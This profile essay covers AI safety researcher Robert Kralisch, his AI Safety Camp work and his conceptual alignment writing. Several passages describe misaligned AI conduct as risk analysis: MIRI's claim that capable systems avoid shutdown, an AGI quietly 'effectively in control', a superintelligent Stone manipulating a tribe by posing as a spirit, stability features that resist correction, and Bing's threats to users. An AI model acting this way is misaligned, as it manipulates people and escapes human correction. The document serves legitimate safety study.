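# Robert Kralisch: the path into AI safety and the work at AI Safety Camp

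## Who Robert Kralisch is, by Kralisch's own account

Robert Kralisch is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Kralisch also helps organize AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which teams work part-time on AI safety projects for about three months. Kralisch first led a project there in 2023 and joined the organizing team in 2024.

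The alignment problem comes from the way developers build modern AI. They repeatedly adjust a very large neural network until its outputs score well on the training data and on whatever feedback they give it, rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule, and then they run tests to find out what they have made. A network can score well for reasons nobody intended, and its developers may notice only when it is used in a situation the tests did not cover. Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing models, but Kralisch works mostly with concepts and designs, asking what a safe system would have to look like. "AI safety" is a broader term that also covers misuse, regulation and campaigns to slow AI development.

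On LessWrong, a discussion forum where a good deal of alignment theory first appears, Kralisch describes working for the camp as a research coordinator, evaluating and supporting projects in technical safety research and "conceptually sound approaches to AI Alignment". Remmelt Ellen, who helped launch the first camp, writes on the public fundraising site Manifund that the two now coordinate the programme together. They divide the work by subject. In its March 2026 fundraiser for the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp directs questions about safety research to Kralisch and questions about projects to stop or pause AI to Ellen.

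### How the camp works

Ellen and the other editors of the Alignment Forum's *AI Safety Camp* entry describe the camp as a non-profit initiative for people with varied skills who want to try working together on an open problem in reducing existential risk, roughly the risk that AI ends or permanently cripples human civilization. In its call for projects for the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp says it aims to make sure that future AIs are "either reasonably safe or not built at all".

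The second half of that phrase matters because it includes people who disagree about nearly everything else. On the home page for the AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, the organizers describe the range of opinion. At one end, people think it is fairly easy to align an AI with some particular human, so the real work is aligning it with everybody or preventing misuse. At the other, people think that keeping a fully autonomous AI safe is literally impossible and that nobody should build one. The organizers also include the view that the field does not know what it is doing and should do some basic research.

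The organizers disagree about this too. Ellen researches why the problem of controlling AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people in all areas) would be unsolvable. Kralisch is looking for collaborators on an "end-to-end strategy" for aligning AGI, which would make little sense if Ellen is right.

An AI Safety Camp project begins with a proposal from one person, now called the project lead and in earlier editions the research lead. For the 2026 edition, the camp asked leads of research projects to have some experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier safety programme. Leads submitted a first draft by late September 2025 and had until 19 October to revise it using the organizers' comments. The organizers judged only the revised version, then published the accepted proposals. Anyone could apply to join a team, and the lead read the applications and chose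 the members by 21 December.

Work ran from an opening weekend in January until 19 April, with final presentations planned for the following week. Teams meet once a week and otherwise set their own hours. Leads and members are each expected to work ten hours a week, which is enough for a small study or a prototype but not much more. In the 2024 edition, AI Safety Camp gave every team a coordinator as well as a research lead. The eleventh edition, in 2026, had 27 public projects, ranging from experiments on language models to a writers' circle for critics of AI companies.

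The organizers see the camp as part incubator and part talent funnel. In a funding appeal for the eleventh edition, they reported that by their own count alumni had founded 10 organisations and taken 43 jobs in AI safety. Some of these people would surely have entered the field without the camp.

### Education, and how far the profiles go

Kralisch's fullest statement about education is on Manifund, where Kralisch claims a background in cognitive science, "including computational mathematics, neural networks, and philosophy of mind". Cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and others, is a fairly natural way into this kind of alignment work. Today's AI systems consist of neural networks, and philosophers of mind have long argued over what it takes for a thing to have beliefs or goals.

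Kralisch also mentions a "thorough engagement" with the perspective of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on aligning superintelligent systems. MIRI is a Californian non-profit and one of the oldest organizations in the field. Its researchers argue, roughly, that an extremely capable system could have almost any goal, and that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off will usually help it reach that goal. They also argue that training gives developers no dependable way to choose the goal. They conclude that a system far more capable than people would probably end up working against them, and that people might have no chance to correct the mistake.

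Other researchers accept parts of this but expect progress to be gradual enough for the failures to show up first in weaker systems, where people can still fix them. The disagreement matters because someone who expects only one try will want a worked-out theory before anybody builds a more powerful system. Kralisch does not say whether the engagement with MIRI's ideas came through formal study or private reading, or how much of the argument Kralisch accepts.

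Kralisch names no university, degree or year of study in any of the profiles, and no other public source seems to supply them. A "background" in a subject could therefore mean a finished degree or a few years of courses. Kralisch also seems to have given no public interview or talk about how the interest in AI safety began. Kralisch's first essay on LessWrong is from October 2021, so the interest had begun by then.

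Kralisch uses the same profile text on LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for more technical work. The version on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, differs by a few words. The profiles are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to several. They are a good record of how Kralisch wants people to understand the work, including which problems matter and whose vocabulary to use, but they don't show whether the research has succeeded.

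These profiles are also poor evidence for dates, since people can edit their profiles at any time. Kralisch's EA Forum profile gives a career stage of "Working (0-5 years)", but that doesn't establish a starting year without knowing when Kralisch chose the label. The LessWrong posts are more useful because they are dated automatically. Kralisch has sixteen there, from 14 October 2021 to 15 April 2026. Seven are Kralisch's own writing on alignment, all from July 2024 or earlier. The other nine, from August 2024 onwards, are about the camp: calls for projects, appeals for money, a list of results, and most recently the announcement of an online "unconference" on the April dates the camp had tentatively set for its final presentations.

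### Research interests

On LessWrong Kralisch lists three branches of research: conceptual clarity, "more inherently interpretable cognitive architectures", and simulator theory.

Kralisch uses "conceptual clarity" to mean settling how people should define words such as agency, intelligence and embodiment. Conclusions about risk depend on these definitions. If "intelligence" just means skill at achieving goals, then a highly intelligent system without goals is a contradiction in terms, and any gain in intelligence makes a system better at pursuing its goals. If it means skill at building accurate models of the world, then a highly intelligent system without goals is at least conceivable, and an engineer might try to build one. Embodiment raises a similar question about where an agent stops and its tools or surroundings begin.

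Theoretical research of this sort, on what agency, goals and intelligence are, is called agent foundations when its purpose is to support alignment. On Manifund, Kralisch calls for "strong Agent Foundations" underneath any new design. The team Kralisch led at the 2023 camp wrote in *Introduction*, the first post in its series on the project, that the alignment community still largely lacked clear frameworks for making progress on the problem. Most of the community's well-regarded work, the team wrote, was "still about becoming less confused", either about current AIs or about the concepts people use to reason about artificial intelligence. Conceptual work is also hard to check. Unlike an experiment, a definition rarely fails plainly, and it can take years to find out that it hasn't helped anyone.

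Kralisch's interest in architectures is closer to engineering. A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole thinking system that specifies its parts, such as a memory and a planner, and how they interact. Most interpretability researchers take a finished neural network and try to work out what its billions of numbers do. The designers of an inherently interpretable architecture would instead arrange the system from the start so that people could follow its reasoning. Kralisch wants such systems to be "inherently interpretable yet flexible" and neurosymbolic, meaning that they combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

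AI researchers of earlier decades built systems entirely from written rules. Anyone could read these systems, but they failed in situations the rules didn't cover. Neural networks handle untidy input far better but are much harder to read. A hybrid might combine the strengths of both. But the neural part might also end up doing all the hard reasoning while the readable part merely describes it, so a designer would have to show that the symbols actually guide what the system does. Kralisch has proposed one such hybrid, the Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture.

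Simulator theory is about language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Kralisch follows the version that janus, a pseudonymous writer, set out in a 2022 essay. Developers first train a language model to predict how a text continues. Having something like a model of a detective helps the network predict the detective's next line, and a page later the same network may produce the murderer's lines equally well. So janus thinks the network is best seen as a simulator and the detective as one of the many characters it can run. The simulator need not share the character's goals or have any of its own.

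If that is right, the question "what does this model want?" is badly put, and people worried about safety should ask which characters a model tends to produce and what could call up a dangerous one. It is less clear how well this picture fits current systems. After the prediction stage, developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for completing tasks, which could favour one steady character or build goals into the network itself. Either way, the theory is relevant to Kralisch's other interests, because anyone applying it has to specify which thing is supposed to be the agent.

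### The "Superoptimiser"

Kralisch also names a concrete goal, which is to work out how to design a cognitively powerful agent that does not become a "Superoptimiser in the limit". Kralisch does not define "Superoptimiser" on LessWrong or in any of the other profiles, and it is not a standard term in alignment research. The interpretation that follows is based on the wider literature.

An optimiser searches through possible actions for the one that scores highest on some measure. When the list of actions is short, the winner is usually sensible. A modest system told to reduce hospital complaints may suggest shorter waiting times. A much stronger system searches a much longer list, which includes making complaints impossible to file, and that scores better still. The harder the search, the more likely the winner is to satisfy the measure but defeat its purpose. "In the limit" is a mathematical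 phrase that here presumably means "as the agent's abilities grow without bound". On this reading, Kralisch wants a design in which a more capable agent does not optimise a single measure ever harder.

Whether such a design can exist is a crux. An agent is useful because it picks actions for their results, which is already a form of optimisation. Someone persuaded by MIRI's arguments will suspect that any agent strong enough to be worth having drifts towards the extreme unless something restrains it, and that a very capable agent will find a way around the restraint. The hopeful answer is that people get a great deal done without maximising anything, so it must be possible for an agent to be useful without maximising.

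One of Kralisch's two comments on the EA Forum suggests how seriously Kralisch takes the danger. Replying to a user who had dismissed a story about a powerful AI as absurd, Kralisch wrote that an AGI told to prevent wars while disturbing world politics as little as possible could plausibly succeed. Kralisch added that a system with very little visible impact might still be "effectively in control", able to stop rival AGIs from ever appearing. If so, a designer could not tell from the absence of upheaval that the agent had stayed within bounds.

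### Building the field

Kralisch has practical interests as well as theoretical ones, and writes on Manifund about wanting to help build the field of AI safety by bringing in "more competent organizers" and supporting outreach that informs the public about AI risks.

The wish for organizers has an obvious source in AI Safety Camp's own shortage of them. When raising money for the eleventh edition, the camp would commit to only 25 projects with Kralisch and Ellen, but to 35 with a third organizer who would help Kralisch evaluate the technical proposals. In a later appeal, the camp was still missing "someone like Linda", a former organizer who had gone back to research. As for outreach, the eleventh edition included a project to start a YouTube channel of short videos about losing control of AI, with a first target of 1,000 subscribers.

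Kralisch's other EA Forum comment, on a post advising people on how to take rejection, is about applications. Kralisch liked the idea of looking at the process from the reviewer's side. Kralisch wrote that reviewers anxious to keep out unsuitable people will also turn away suitable ones, who should not take it to heart.

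## First essay, first grant and a project at the 2023 camp

Kralisch's earliest LessWrong post, from 14 October 2021, comments on *AGI Safety From First Principles*, a long essay that the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published in September 2020. The essay sets out what Ngo calls the second species argument: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will end up controlling humanity's future. Ngo was most confident in the first step and least confident in the second.

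Kralisch quoted and replied to the essay passage by passage, and warned readers not to expect a balanced review because the replies concentrated on points of disagreement. Kralisch accepted Ngo's conclusion and ranking of the four steps, but thought the danger was clearer than the essay made it seem. The post is good evidence of what Kralisch thought at the time, but with a vote score of three and no comments, it doesn't show that anyone else was persuaded.

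### Three replies to Ngo

Ngo argued that training has to select for agency, roughly the ability to form goals and plan towards them, and that intelligence alone does not produce it. A language model might learn to answer questions that no human can answer and still have no goals. Ngo compared such a model to the human visual system, which does very useful processing without being especially goal-directed.

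Kralisch largely agreed, but pointed out that somebody could put the model inside a system that does have goals. Kralisch's example is a mediocre stock-trading program that asks a superintelligent oracle, a system that only answers questions and has no goals of its own, how to maximise profit. The oracle would supply the capability the program lacks, so together they might amount to a very capable agent. Kralisch also thought this step would be easy, since it takes much less work to turn a competent system into an agent than to make an incompetent system competent.

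This doesn't refute Ngo, who was writing about what training produces, not what people might later build from it. But it is a problem for the plan to build less agentic AGIs first and use them to help align the more agentic ones, which Ngo attributed to most safety researchers. Kralisch called the plan prudent but "a bit shallow". Kralisch argued that if the passive systems are so easy to convert, it could be dangerous to develop them while putting research on agents on hold.

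It matters whether the trading program or the oracle does the planning. A program that requests only a company's likely earnings still has to decide what to do with the answer. If the program requests a complete plan, the oracle has to work through long chains of actions and consequences, which Kralisch described as planning "for someone else". Ngo had suggested that an oracle might not need to plan at all.

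Later events partly support both Kralisch and Ngo. By spring 2023, programmers were writing scripts that turned ordinary language models into rough agents, much as Kralisch had expected. But those agents were unreliable, and developers went on to train models specifically for long tasks, which fits Ngo's claim that agency needs selection.

In the second reply, Ngo expected an AGI to improve itself mainly by changing its design or training process and then retraining. To keep its goals through retraining, the AGI would have to solve many of the problems that human safety researchers are working on. This made Ngo more optimistic that people would solve them before a misaligned AGI began to improve itself.

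Kralisch did not follow the reasoning. If the problem is fairly simple, the AGI will solve it quickly, and if it is hard even for the AGI, people are unlikely to solve it first. The optimism therefore seems to depend on the AGI being a worse researcher than a team of humans.

That is a good objection to treating the obstacle as a guarantee, but Ngo claimed only that an AGI that has to stop and solve a hard problem is less dangerous than one that doesn't. People also have a head start, and the first AGI to face the problem might be no better at research than they are. But the AGI's version of the problem may be easier, because it only has to preserve goals it already has, while people have to work out which goals they want and then get them into the system. The obstacle might therefore give people some time, but nobody knows how much, and Kralisch was probably right not to take much comfort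 from it.

The third and shortest reply is about three ways Ngo listed to make AI systems more transparent. Researchers could build tools to inspect trained networks, reward systems during training for explaining themselves or behaving predictably, or design systems that are easier to interpret from the start. Kralisch preferred rewards to inspection tools, and wrote that designing for interpretability would "heavily inhibit competence", though perhaps not "fatally", and might make the systems more human-like.

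Ngo was sceptical too. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, searches through possible sequences of moves, so people can see which ones it evaluates. But this relies on an exact model of the game. An agent in the wider world has to plan with compressed approximations, which are much harder to read, and Ngo suspected that transparent designs would not keep up with opaque ones. Kralisch agreed with Ngo and gave no separate argument for this disadvantage.

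Kralisch also sketched a cautious way to develop an AGI. Developers would first bring a simple system to a minimum level of general intelligence, where they could still change its goals fairly freely. They would then teach it a simplified version of human intentions and keep it at that level for extensive testing before scaling it up. The 2023 project included a similar idea of growing a system in small, tested steps.

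### The grant

Between the commentary and the camp, Kralisch had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a fund within EA Funds that has paid many people to start work in AI safety. A secondary website dates the grant to the first quarter of 2022 and lists it as $24,000 for 12 months of independent research, upskilling and finding a stable position. The camp's fundraising page on Manifund confirms only that the LTFF once supported Kralisch.

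Kralisch's name is in neither of two payout reports from the fund, and neither has an anonymous entry for $24,000. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues list the grants from late 2021, and Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, list those from January 2022 to April 2023. Both lists are incomplete because two grantees in the earlier period and 52 in the later one asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. The missing name is therefore only weak evidence against the secondary website's account, but that website is still the only source for the grant's amount, purpose and date.

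If the amount is right, the grant was fairly small. The 327 grants that Bergal and colleagues count for 2022 and early 2023 averaged about $37,000. One grantee received $25,000 for a 12-month move into technical alignment research, while another received $96,000 for a year of upskilling. Such differences are weak evidence of how the managers rated people, because for new grantees they often aimed for roughly 70% of what the person could earn in industry in the same location, and they also considered the amount requested.

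Early 2022 was also a relatively good time to apply. The managers became stricter at the end of that year, when less money was available, and estimated that their new standard would have ruled out 28% of their earlier 2022 grants.

The grant's results are unclear. Kralisch published nothing on LessWrong between the 2021 commentary and a progress report from the camp on 2 April 2023, though a person can spend a year learning without publishing anything. Kralisch must have written the camp proposal before applications for the 2023 edition opened, but no public source connects it with the grant.

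No public source seems to place Kralisch in an earlier edition of the camp or in another training programme. Kralisch's EA Forum and LessWrong profiles mention neither, but both are short, so Kralisch may have taken part in one without listing it.

### The team at the eighth camp

The eighth AI Safety Camp ran online from 4 March to 18 June 2023, with fourteen teams. Kralisch was the research lead of one team and reported never having led a research project before. Ellen led another team, on why AGI might be impossible to control.

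Four people joined Kralisch. Anton Zheltoukhov did research and coordinated the team, arranging meetings and checking on people's tasks. Sohaib Imran worked on a prototype and on how an AI system could form abstractions. David Liu studied preferences, and Johnnie Pascalidis brought a neuroscience perspective and looked for gaps in the others' reasoning.

At the camp's minimum of ten hours a week, a team of five would work about 750 hours over fifteen weeks, a little over four months of full-time work for one person. The organizers hoped to pay members at least $500 a month but could not promise it when they opened applications, because a confirmed grant had fallen through. Bergal and colleagues list a $72,500 grant to Ellen for these stipends, approved in December 2022.

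The team set out to clarify and evaluate two frameworks for alignment research: inherently interpretable architectures, which Kralisch still lists as a research interest, and positive attractors. A positive attractor is a feature built into a system or its training that makes it resist many kinds of harmful change. Many people were moving into AI safety after seeing GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that spring, and there was no consensus on what a solution would look like. The team therefore thought it sensible to pursue several fairly independent approaches, including new frameworks.

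Kralisch planned the project in two stages. Members first explored questions that interested them and formed their own views of the two frameworks, then compared those views and tried to reach shared conclusions. Kralisch gave presentations on computation, intelligence and agency, met people one to one, and asked them why they thought their approach was useful. This approach gives a small team a better chance of noticing that its leader is wrong, but it also takes time. The work didn't fully merge, so the final posts still had sections marked with individual authors' initials.

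After a month, Kralisch estimated the pace at only about 75% of the target. Abstraction had become the main topic because many of the team's other questions depended on it. Kralisch had also used the first report to draft an account of how competence differs from intelligence.

Kralisch's larger ambition was a research cycle in which the team would use theory to design a small system and predict its behaviour, then build it, test the prediction, and revise the theory. The goal for the camp was to get most of the prerequisites in place. Zheltoukhov's notes include some possible first experiments, such as a simple grid world with a few objects, or three labyrinths with different rules to test whether a system could recognise which rules applied. Another idea was killing the dragon in the computer game Minecraft, but the modern version was too complicated. The team reported no test results in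 its closing summary, and the members described their research as mostly conceptual, so the cycle apparently did not start during the camp.

### Interpretable architectures

The team's main example was Kralisch's Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture (PSCA). Existing cognitive architectures are also fairly readable, and Zheltoukhov acknowledges in notes that an updated one might have worked. But the team wanted a cleaner start, partly to isolate processes it cared about, such as how a system forms abstractions and preferences.

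The team wanted a modular system, in which separate parts do separate jobs, so that researchers could trace an output back through its intermediate steps. In an ordinary neural network, the relevant computation may be spread over an enormous number of neurons. The team also wanted direct access, meaning that people could read the system's computations without asking another AI to explain them. If a system does all its reasoning in a graph, a network of labelled points and links, any plan to deceive somebody has to be in the graph too, where a person could find it.

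The team recognised some of the problems with this. The basic computations are likely to be mathematical, so somebody may still have to convert them into a readable form. A system that reasoned in human language might lose flexibility or precision. A large graph could be readable at every point but incomprehensible as a whole.

Pascalidis's discussion of understanding bears on that last problem. A child may know that faulty wiring burned down a house, because a parent said so, without understanding how wiring can start a fire. Similarly, a researcher might name the module that produced an answer without understanding how the module produced it. Pascalidis suggested a higher standard, in which researchers understand how the causes fit together and can apply that understanding to a different system.

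Imran worked on the concepts that would go into such a system. The first idea was to represent abstractions as links in a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of points. But such a link is just a set of known things, so it gives the system no way to place an object it has never seen. The team then considered treating abstractions as regions in a space. Colour would be a dimension and red a cluster along it, so a new object could still fall near the cluster.

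By the end of the camp, Imran had identified discrete autoencoders as a promising mechanism. These neural networks compress something continuous, such as an image, into a limited set of codes that can act as symbols, and then try to reconstruct the original. Deciding how much to compress is difficult. A system that only has to predict its own simplified picture of the world tends to make that picture too simple, because simple pictures are easy to predict, while one that has to predict the world itself tends to keep too much detail. Imran suggested letting the system's current objective set the level of compression, much as human attention does.

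According to the natural abstractions hypothesis, sufficiently advanced agents tend to form similar abstractions of the world. If so, a system's concepts should resemble human ones, and its symbols should be reasonably easy for people to interpret. But people could misread the graph even with full access to it if the hypothesis is false.

Kralisch's main contribution to the final write-up was proposing a method in which researchers start with a small system they definitely understand and expand it a little. Before training the expanded system, they predict what it will learn and how quickly, given its training data, objective and training time. If the prediction fails, they go back to the theory before expanding the system further. They also take smaller steps as the system approaches human abilities. Kralisch expected a good part of the predictive power to come from understanding the training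 data, not just the architecture.

This seems like a strength of the proposal, since a forecast, unlike a definition, can clearly fail. But Kralisch acknowledged that the standard for a successful prediction is negotiable, and researchers in a hurry might lower it. The proposal is also in tension with the 2021 commentary, in which Kralisch argued that cognition can improve explosively and that one small addition might make a new range of abilities possible. If so, a small design change could greatly increase capability, and the researchers would learn this from the failed prediction only after they had trained the system.

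The team concluded that interpretable architectures were a promising complement to existing interpretability research, limited mainly by the time needed to do the work rigorously. The framework would become more relevant if researchers had more time, or if they could safely automate some of the manual labour of scaling up symbolic systems. Better AI coding tools might do some of it, but someone would then have to check that what they added was interpretable.

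This view is more hopeful than the one Kralisch took in 2021, but perhaps less of a reversal than it first appears, because the 2021 comment allowed for designs that lose a lot of competence without becoming useless. According to Zheltoukhov's 2023 notes, the system only had to work well enough for researchers to study interesting behaviour and apply the lessons to mainstream AI, and building a competitive architecture was not the main purpose. That makes a loss of performance easier to accept, but it doesn't show that the loss is small. Kralisch does not seem to have explained the change publicly.

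### Positive attractors

The name comes from the study of dynamical systems, where an attractor is a set of states that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and rolls back if nudged. The team wanted to find features that would similarly pull an AI system back towards safe behaviour, even after something went wrong that the designers hadn't foreseen.

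Liu contrasted positive attractors with negative ones, which are states that lead to failures such as deception or following an instruction literally in a way that defeats its purpose. A positive attractor would not make a system aligned, and Liu compared it to a vaccine against unaligned behaviour "rather than an antidote".

Liu's main example was the meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. The craving remains, but the second preference can push the smoker towards choices that weaken it over time. Likewise, an AI system might find a way to score well by cheating but have a standing preference against becoming a system that cheats. It could then notice and resist its own drift towards cheating, so people would not have to list every form of cheating in advance.

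People often act against their meta-preferences, as the smoker does, and Liu noted that it was unclear whether such preferences would influence an AI's choices. A good meta-preference is also hard to specify. Zheltoukhov's notes outline a procedure that inverts a known failure, with a middle step that reads "magic that relies on common sense". "Magic" is a candid description of the difficult step, because a system with reliable common sense about human intentions would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

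Resistance to change can also make mistakes harder to fix. If developers build in the wrong feature, or get the right one slightly wrong, the system may resist correction just as it would resist a harmful change. They would need to keep the system stable against accidents and drift while leaving it open to correction, and it isn't obvious that one mechanism can do both.

The team thought the framework might lead to partial or even full solutions to the alignment problem, but worried that it could encourage less safe research and distract people from a strict security mindset, which assumes that a system will fail in unforeseen ways until somebody shows otherwise. If the framework promised protection against failures nobody understands yet, people could easily use that as an excuse not to study them. The team considered some projects safe, including research on "checkpointing" a model during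 training to keep it from taking unintended shortcuts.

*Intro to Ontogenetic Curriculum*, a related project apparently by Zheltoukhov, proposes to map how minds develop and use the findings in research on positive attractors. The author warns that, depending on the line of research, the project could range from "pretty safe" to capability research that should stop immediately. Researchers who learn how to shape a system's development so that it becomes stable and well-behaved may also learn how to make it more capable.

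The team also suspected that much of this research needed unusual care and accountability, and that the people most drawn to it might not be the most careful. It therefore wanted better standards for judging such research before recommending positive attractors as a major framework for the field.

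## The essays of 2024 on intelligence, agency and interpretable design

On 29 April 2024, Kralisch published five essays on LessWrong within 36 minutes. Kralisch called them "hopefully relatively refined drafts" and invited criticism. The essays begin with a definition of intelligence and end with a design for an AI system, and several of the ideas come from the 2023 camp project. They received 16 comments in total, including Kralisch's replies, and the highest-scoring essay has a vote score of 23.

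The questions behind the essays predate 2024. *Interview with Robert Kralisch on Simulators* records that Kralisch became interested in AI safety around the time Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and that one of the open questions was what intelligence is. Will Petillo, who later led a camp project on simulator theory, conducted the interview, apparently in 2024, since Kralisch mentions Claude 3 as the latest system in use. Kralisch dropped out of a computer science course, later studied cognitive science, and decided that university teaching was too far from the problems discussed on LessWrong. Kralisch then took the AI Safety Fundamentals course, probably in 2021, and met people there who could recommend the work before the application to the LTFF.

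### Competence, understanding and intelligence

The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, Kralisch argues that this definition describes general competence rather than intelligence. An agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals, but it would be odd to call it less intelligent. Kralisch raises the same objection to treating companies as existing superintelligences. A company can do more than one person can, but it also acts on the world in very different ways, so its success may have little to do with better thinking.

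Kralisch had drafted the alternative definitions for the camp team's first report in 2023. Competence is the ability to achieve goals in an environment, and it depends on what an agent can perceive, what it can change, and the hardware and software it thinks with. Cognition translates perception into action. Understanding is an efficient translation, usually a set of models that predict the relevant parts of the environment. Intelligence is whatever creates and updates those models.

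The 2024 essay adds a simpler mechanism, a lookup table that links each observation directly to an action. Kralisch also mentions a process that improves how an agent learns, but says little about it because the details could help people build dangerous systems.

Kralisch's extreme case is an agent with direct control over every part of its surroundings. Suppose it wants ten lamps to be on. It can set them all to "on" whatever state they are in, so it doesn't need to see them. If it instead has only ten buttons, each of which flips one lamp, it has to see which lamps are off and needs a model of which button controls which lamp. If the model is right, intelligence adds nothing, and an agent that cannot learn does as well as one that can. But if somebody rewires the buttons, the agent that cannot learn will keep pressing the wrong ones.

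Before the rewiring, nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them, so Kralisch concludes that behaviour reveals an agent's intelligence only in circumstances new to it. A system that has stopped learning may still be very competent. Most AI systems of the time could not update their weights after release, so in Kralisch's terms they could have a lot of understanding and little intelligence. Language models are a partial exception, because the text they produce becomes context for what they produce next.

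One reader liked the distinction but objected to the word "intelligence", which people use for almost any mental ability and especially for solving problems. The reader imagined a hunter-gatherer who cannot climb a thorny tree and works out how to knock down the fruit with a long branch. Kralisch replied that this might not require intelligence in the essay's sense, since the person could be combining existing knowledge about branches and loose objects. His reply is consistent, but it means many ordinary tests of intelligence would really test understanding. Kralisch accepted that it was probably better to avoid the word "intelligence" for now, but he had not found a good replacement.

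Another reader suggested "epistemic rationality", the ability to form accurate beliefs from experience. A system could have this ability without wanting to change anything, and Kralisch agreed that the term matched the essay's idea of intelligence very well. But a developer can't tell from a definition whether training would produce such a system.

The same reader wanted to separate intelligence from generality, since AlphaGo is brilliant at only one game. Kralisch thought generality was fairly trivial in principle, because a small set of basic functions is enough to model any sequence of data. The difficulty is finding a good model with limited time and computing power.

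### Where to draw the lines

An agent with limited resources has to simplify, and in *Referential Containment* Kralisch proposes a rule for doing so. He represents a physical system as a graph, with points for pieces of information and links for the relationships between them. The rule is to divide the system in two where the split cuts the fewest links. Each part can then be understood mostly on its own, and how one affects the other can be described briefly.

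A whole apple is one object by this rule because its parts move together. Cutting it makes it easier to treat the halves as two objects, although they usually stay close together. Which links matter depends on the agent's goal, but the choice isn't arbitrary. If a scene contains four clear clusters, an agent will usually gain more by describing those four in more detail than by inventing a fifth.

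Taken literally, the rule often separates one loosely attached point from everything else, because that line crosses the fewest links. Programmers who divide images into objects this way usually add a penalty for lopsided cuts. Kralisch suggests giving some links more weight than others, which might help, but offers no formula.

A reader compared the idea to principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises many measurements with a few combinations that capture most of the variation. Kralisch answered that the method works on lists of numbers, not graphs, and might not help with the reverse task of breaking a concept into parts when an agent needs more detail. Kralisch also posted a comparison by Claude 3, but warned that Claude tends to be encouraging and might be overrating the idea.

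The agent's boundary is harder to draw. In *Extended Embodiment*, Kralisch imagines a superintelligent Stone that can perceive and talk but cannot move. It achieves very little while it lies on a beach. Then a tribe finds it, and the Stone learns to play the part of a holy spirit. The tribe soon acts as its arms and legs, and the Stone later sets up institutions so that it no longer has to supervise everyone.

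Kralisch calls such arrangements "automated regulators", meaning processes that an agent sets up or takes over and that then run with little supervision. A forest near the village can become one too, once the Stone has mapped it and organised sustainable hunting there. The forest is then "captured territory" and needs only occasional inspection. Kralisch's main claim is that an agent extends its body by bringing such systems under its control.

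This fits the example of the lost legs, since the Stone gains enormous competence while its intelligence may stay the same. The Stone example also goes further than Kralisch's 2021 example of the oracle, because the Stone itself recruits the people who act on its words. But the essay gives no clear rule for when something becomes part of the body. The tribe has its own goals, and Kralisch only briefly mentions several agents sharing a territory they want to use differently.

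The only commenter asked whether ChatGPT's body would be the software, the computers, the data centre, the people operating it, or everything down to the water supply. Kralisch didn't reply. Going by the essay, the answer would presumably depend on the problem at hand, because Kralisch suggests counting only the regulators relevant to that problem. Kralisch had not attempted a full formalization and wanted to read more of the literature first.

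### Simulators and agents

The Stone can control the tribe only if it can predict what people will do. In *How are Simulators and Agents related?*, Kralisch suggests that agents in general tend to develop simulators and that simulators tend to produce agents.

Kralisch's argument for the first half is that the world is too large for an agent to model completely, so it helps to load only the current scene and apply general rules to predict what comes next. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Someone with a good simulator can store a video of a falling apple as little more than the first frame and the strength of gravity.

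Kralisch points out that other agents are among the most important things for an animal to predict, and that people wrote the text language models learn from. He adds that even a simulator with no particular purpose might keep running until everything in it becomes inert or it produces a pattern that maintains itself, as physics eventually produced living things.

The second half is weaker. A star maintains a complicated pattern for billions of years, so persistence isn't enough to make something an agent. Kralisch also concludes that every agent is embedded in some kind of simulator, but this is almost true by definition because Kralisch counts physics as a simulator. Kralisch calls the essay, which received no comments, "handwavy" and admits to having no idea whether the central suspicion is true.

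In the essay, Kralisch warns that training a language model might produce, inside the simulator, a reasoner that pursues goals and helps the whole system predict better. Training could then strengthen that reasoner, and the system would no longer be a neutral simulator. Kralisch had not yet worked out how serious this danger was.

In the interview with Petillo, Kralisch calls simulator theory "just a model" and gives concrete examples of how language models differ from oracles and agents. He says an oracle should give its best answer however politely it is asked, but language models often do better when the prompt includes "please". An agent should care about its goals from one scene to the next, but a model trained only to predict text will drop a character as soon as the scene changes.

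Kralisch also uses the theory to explain why chatbots misbehave. Developers often give a chatbot a hidden list of strict rules, and the model may treat the list as evidence that its character is likely to break them. This is one proposed explanation for why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Stories also contain many villains who pretend to be helpful and very few good characters who pretend to be villains, so a long conversation may be more likely to turn a helpful character bad than to turn a bad one helpful. Kralisch says that researchers have not studied this effect particularly well. They could test it by varying the rules and the length of the conversation, whereas most of the essay's claims are harder to test.

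### The Prop-room and Stage

In *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture* (PSCA), Kralisch proposes building a simulator out of parts that people can inspect. Kralisch takes the idea from the human brain, which seems to run a continuous simulation of the current scene, with more detail where it matters.

The Prop-room stores general concepts and the relationships between them. It should contain one concept of a tree that the system can adapt to different species, rather than a record of every tree the agent has seen. The Stage represents the present scene. Both are hypergraphs, which the 2023 team had first considered for representing abstractions. A separate memory holds maps and particular places that would take too long to reconstruct.

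Suppose a hungry agent sees a fruit tree. Its perception module, probably a neural network, matches what the agent sees to concepts in the Prop-room. The system copies those concepts to the Stage, perhaps with the fruit in detail and the hill behind it as a rough shape. The goal of finding food, also on the Stage, becomes the concrete goal of reaching that fruit.

The system then uses constraint satisfaction, narrowing down uncertain values using the ones it is fairly sure of. One uncertain value is the agent's own next action. If the fruit is to the left and a rock blocks the direct path, few sensible actions remain. The system predicts the next state of the Stage, including what the agent will do, and compares the prediction with what it senses. It learns from the errors by updating the Prop-room.

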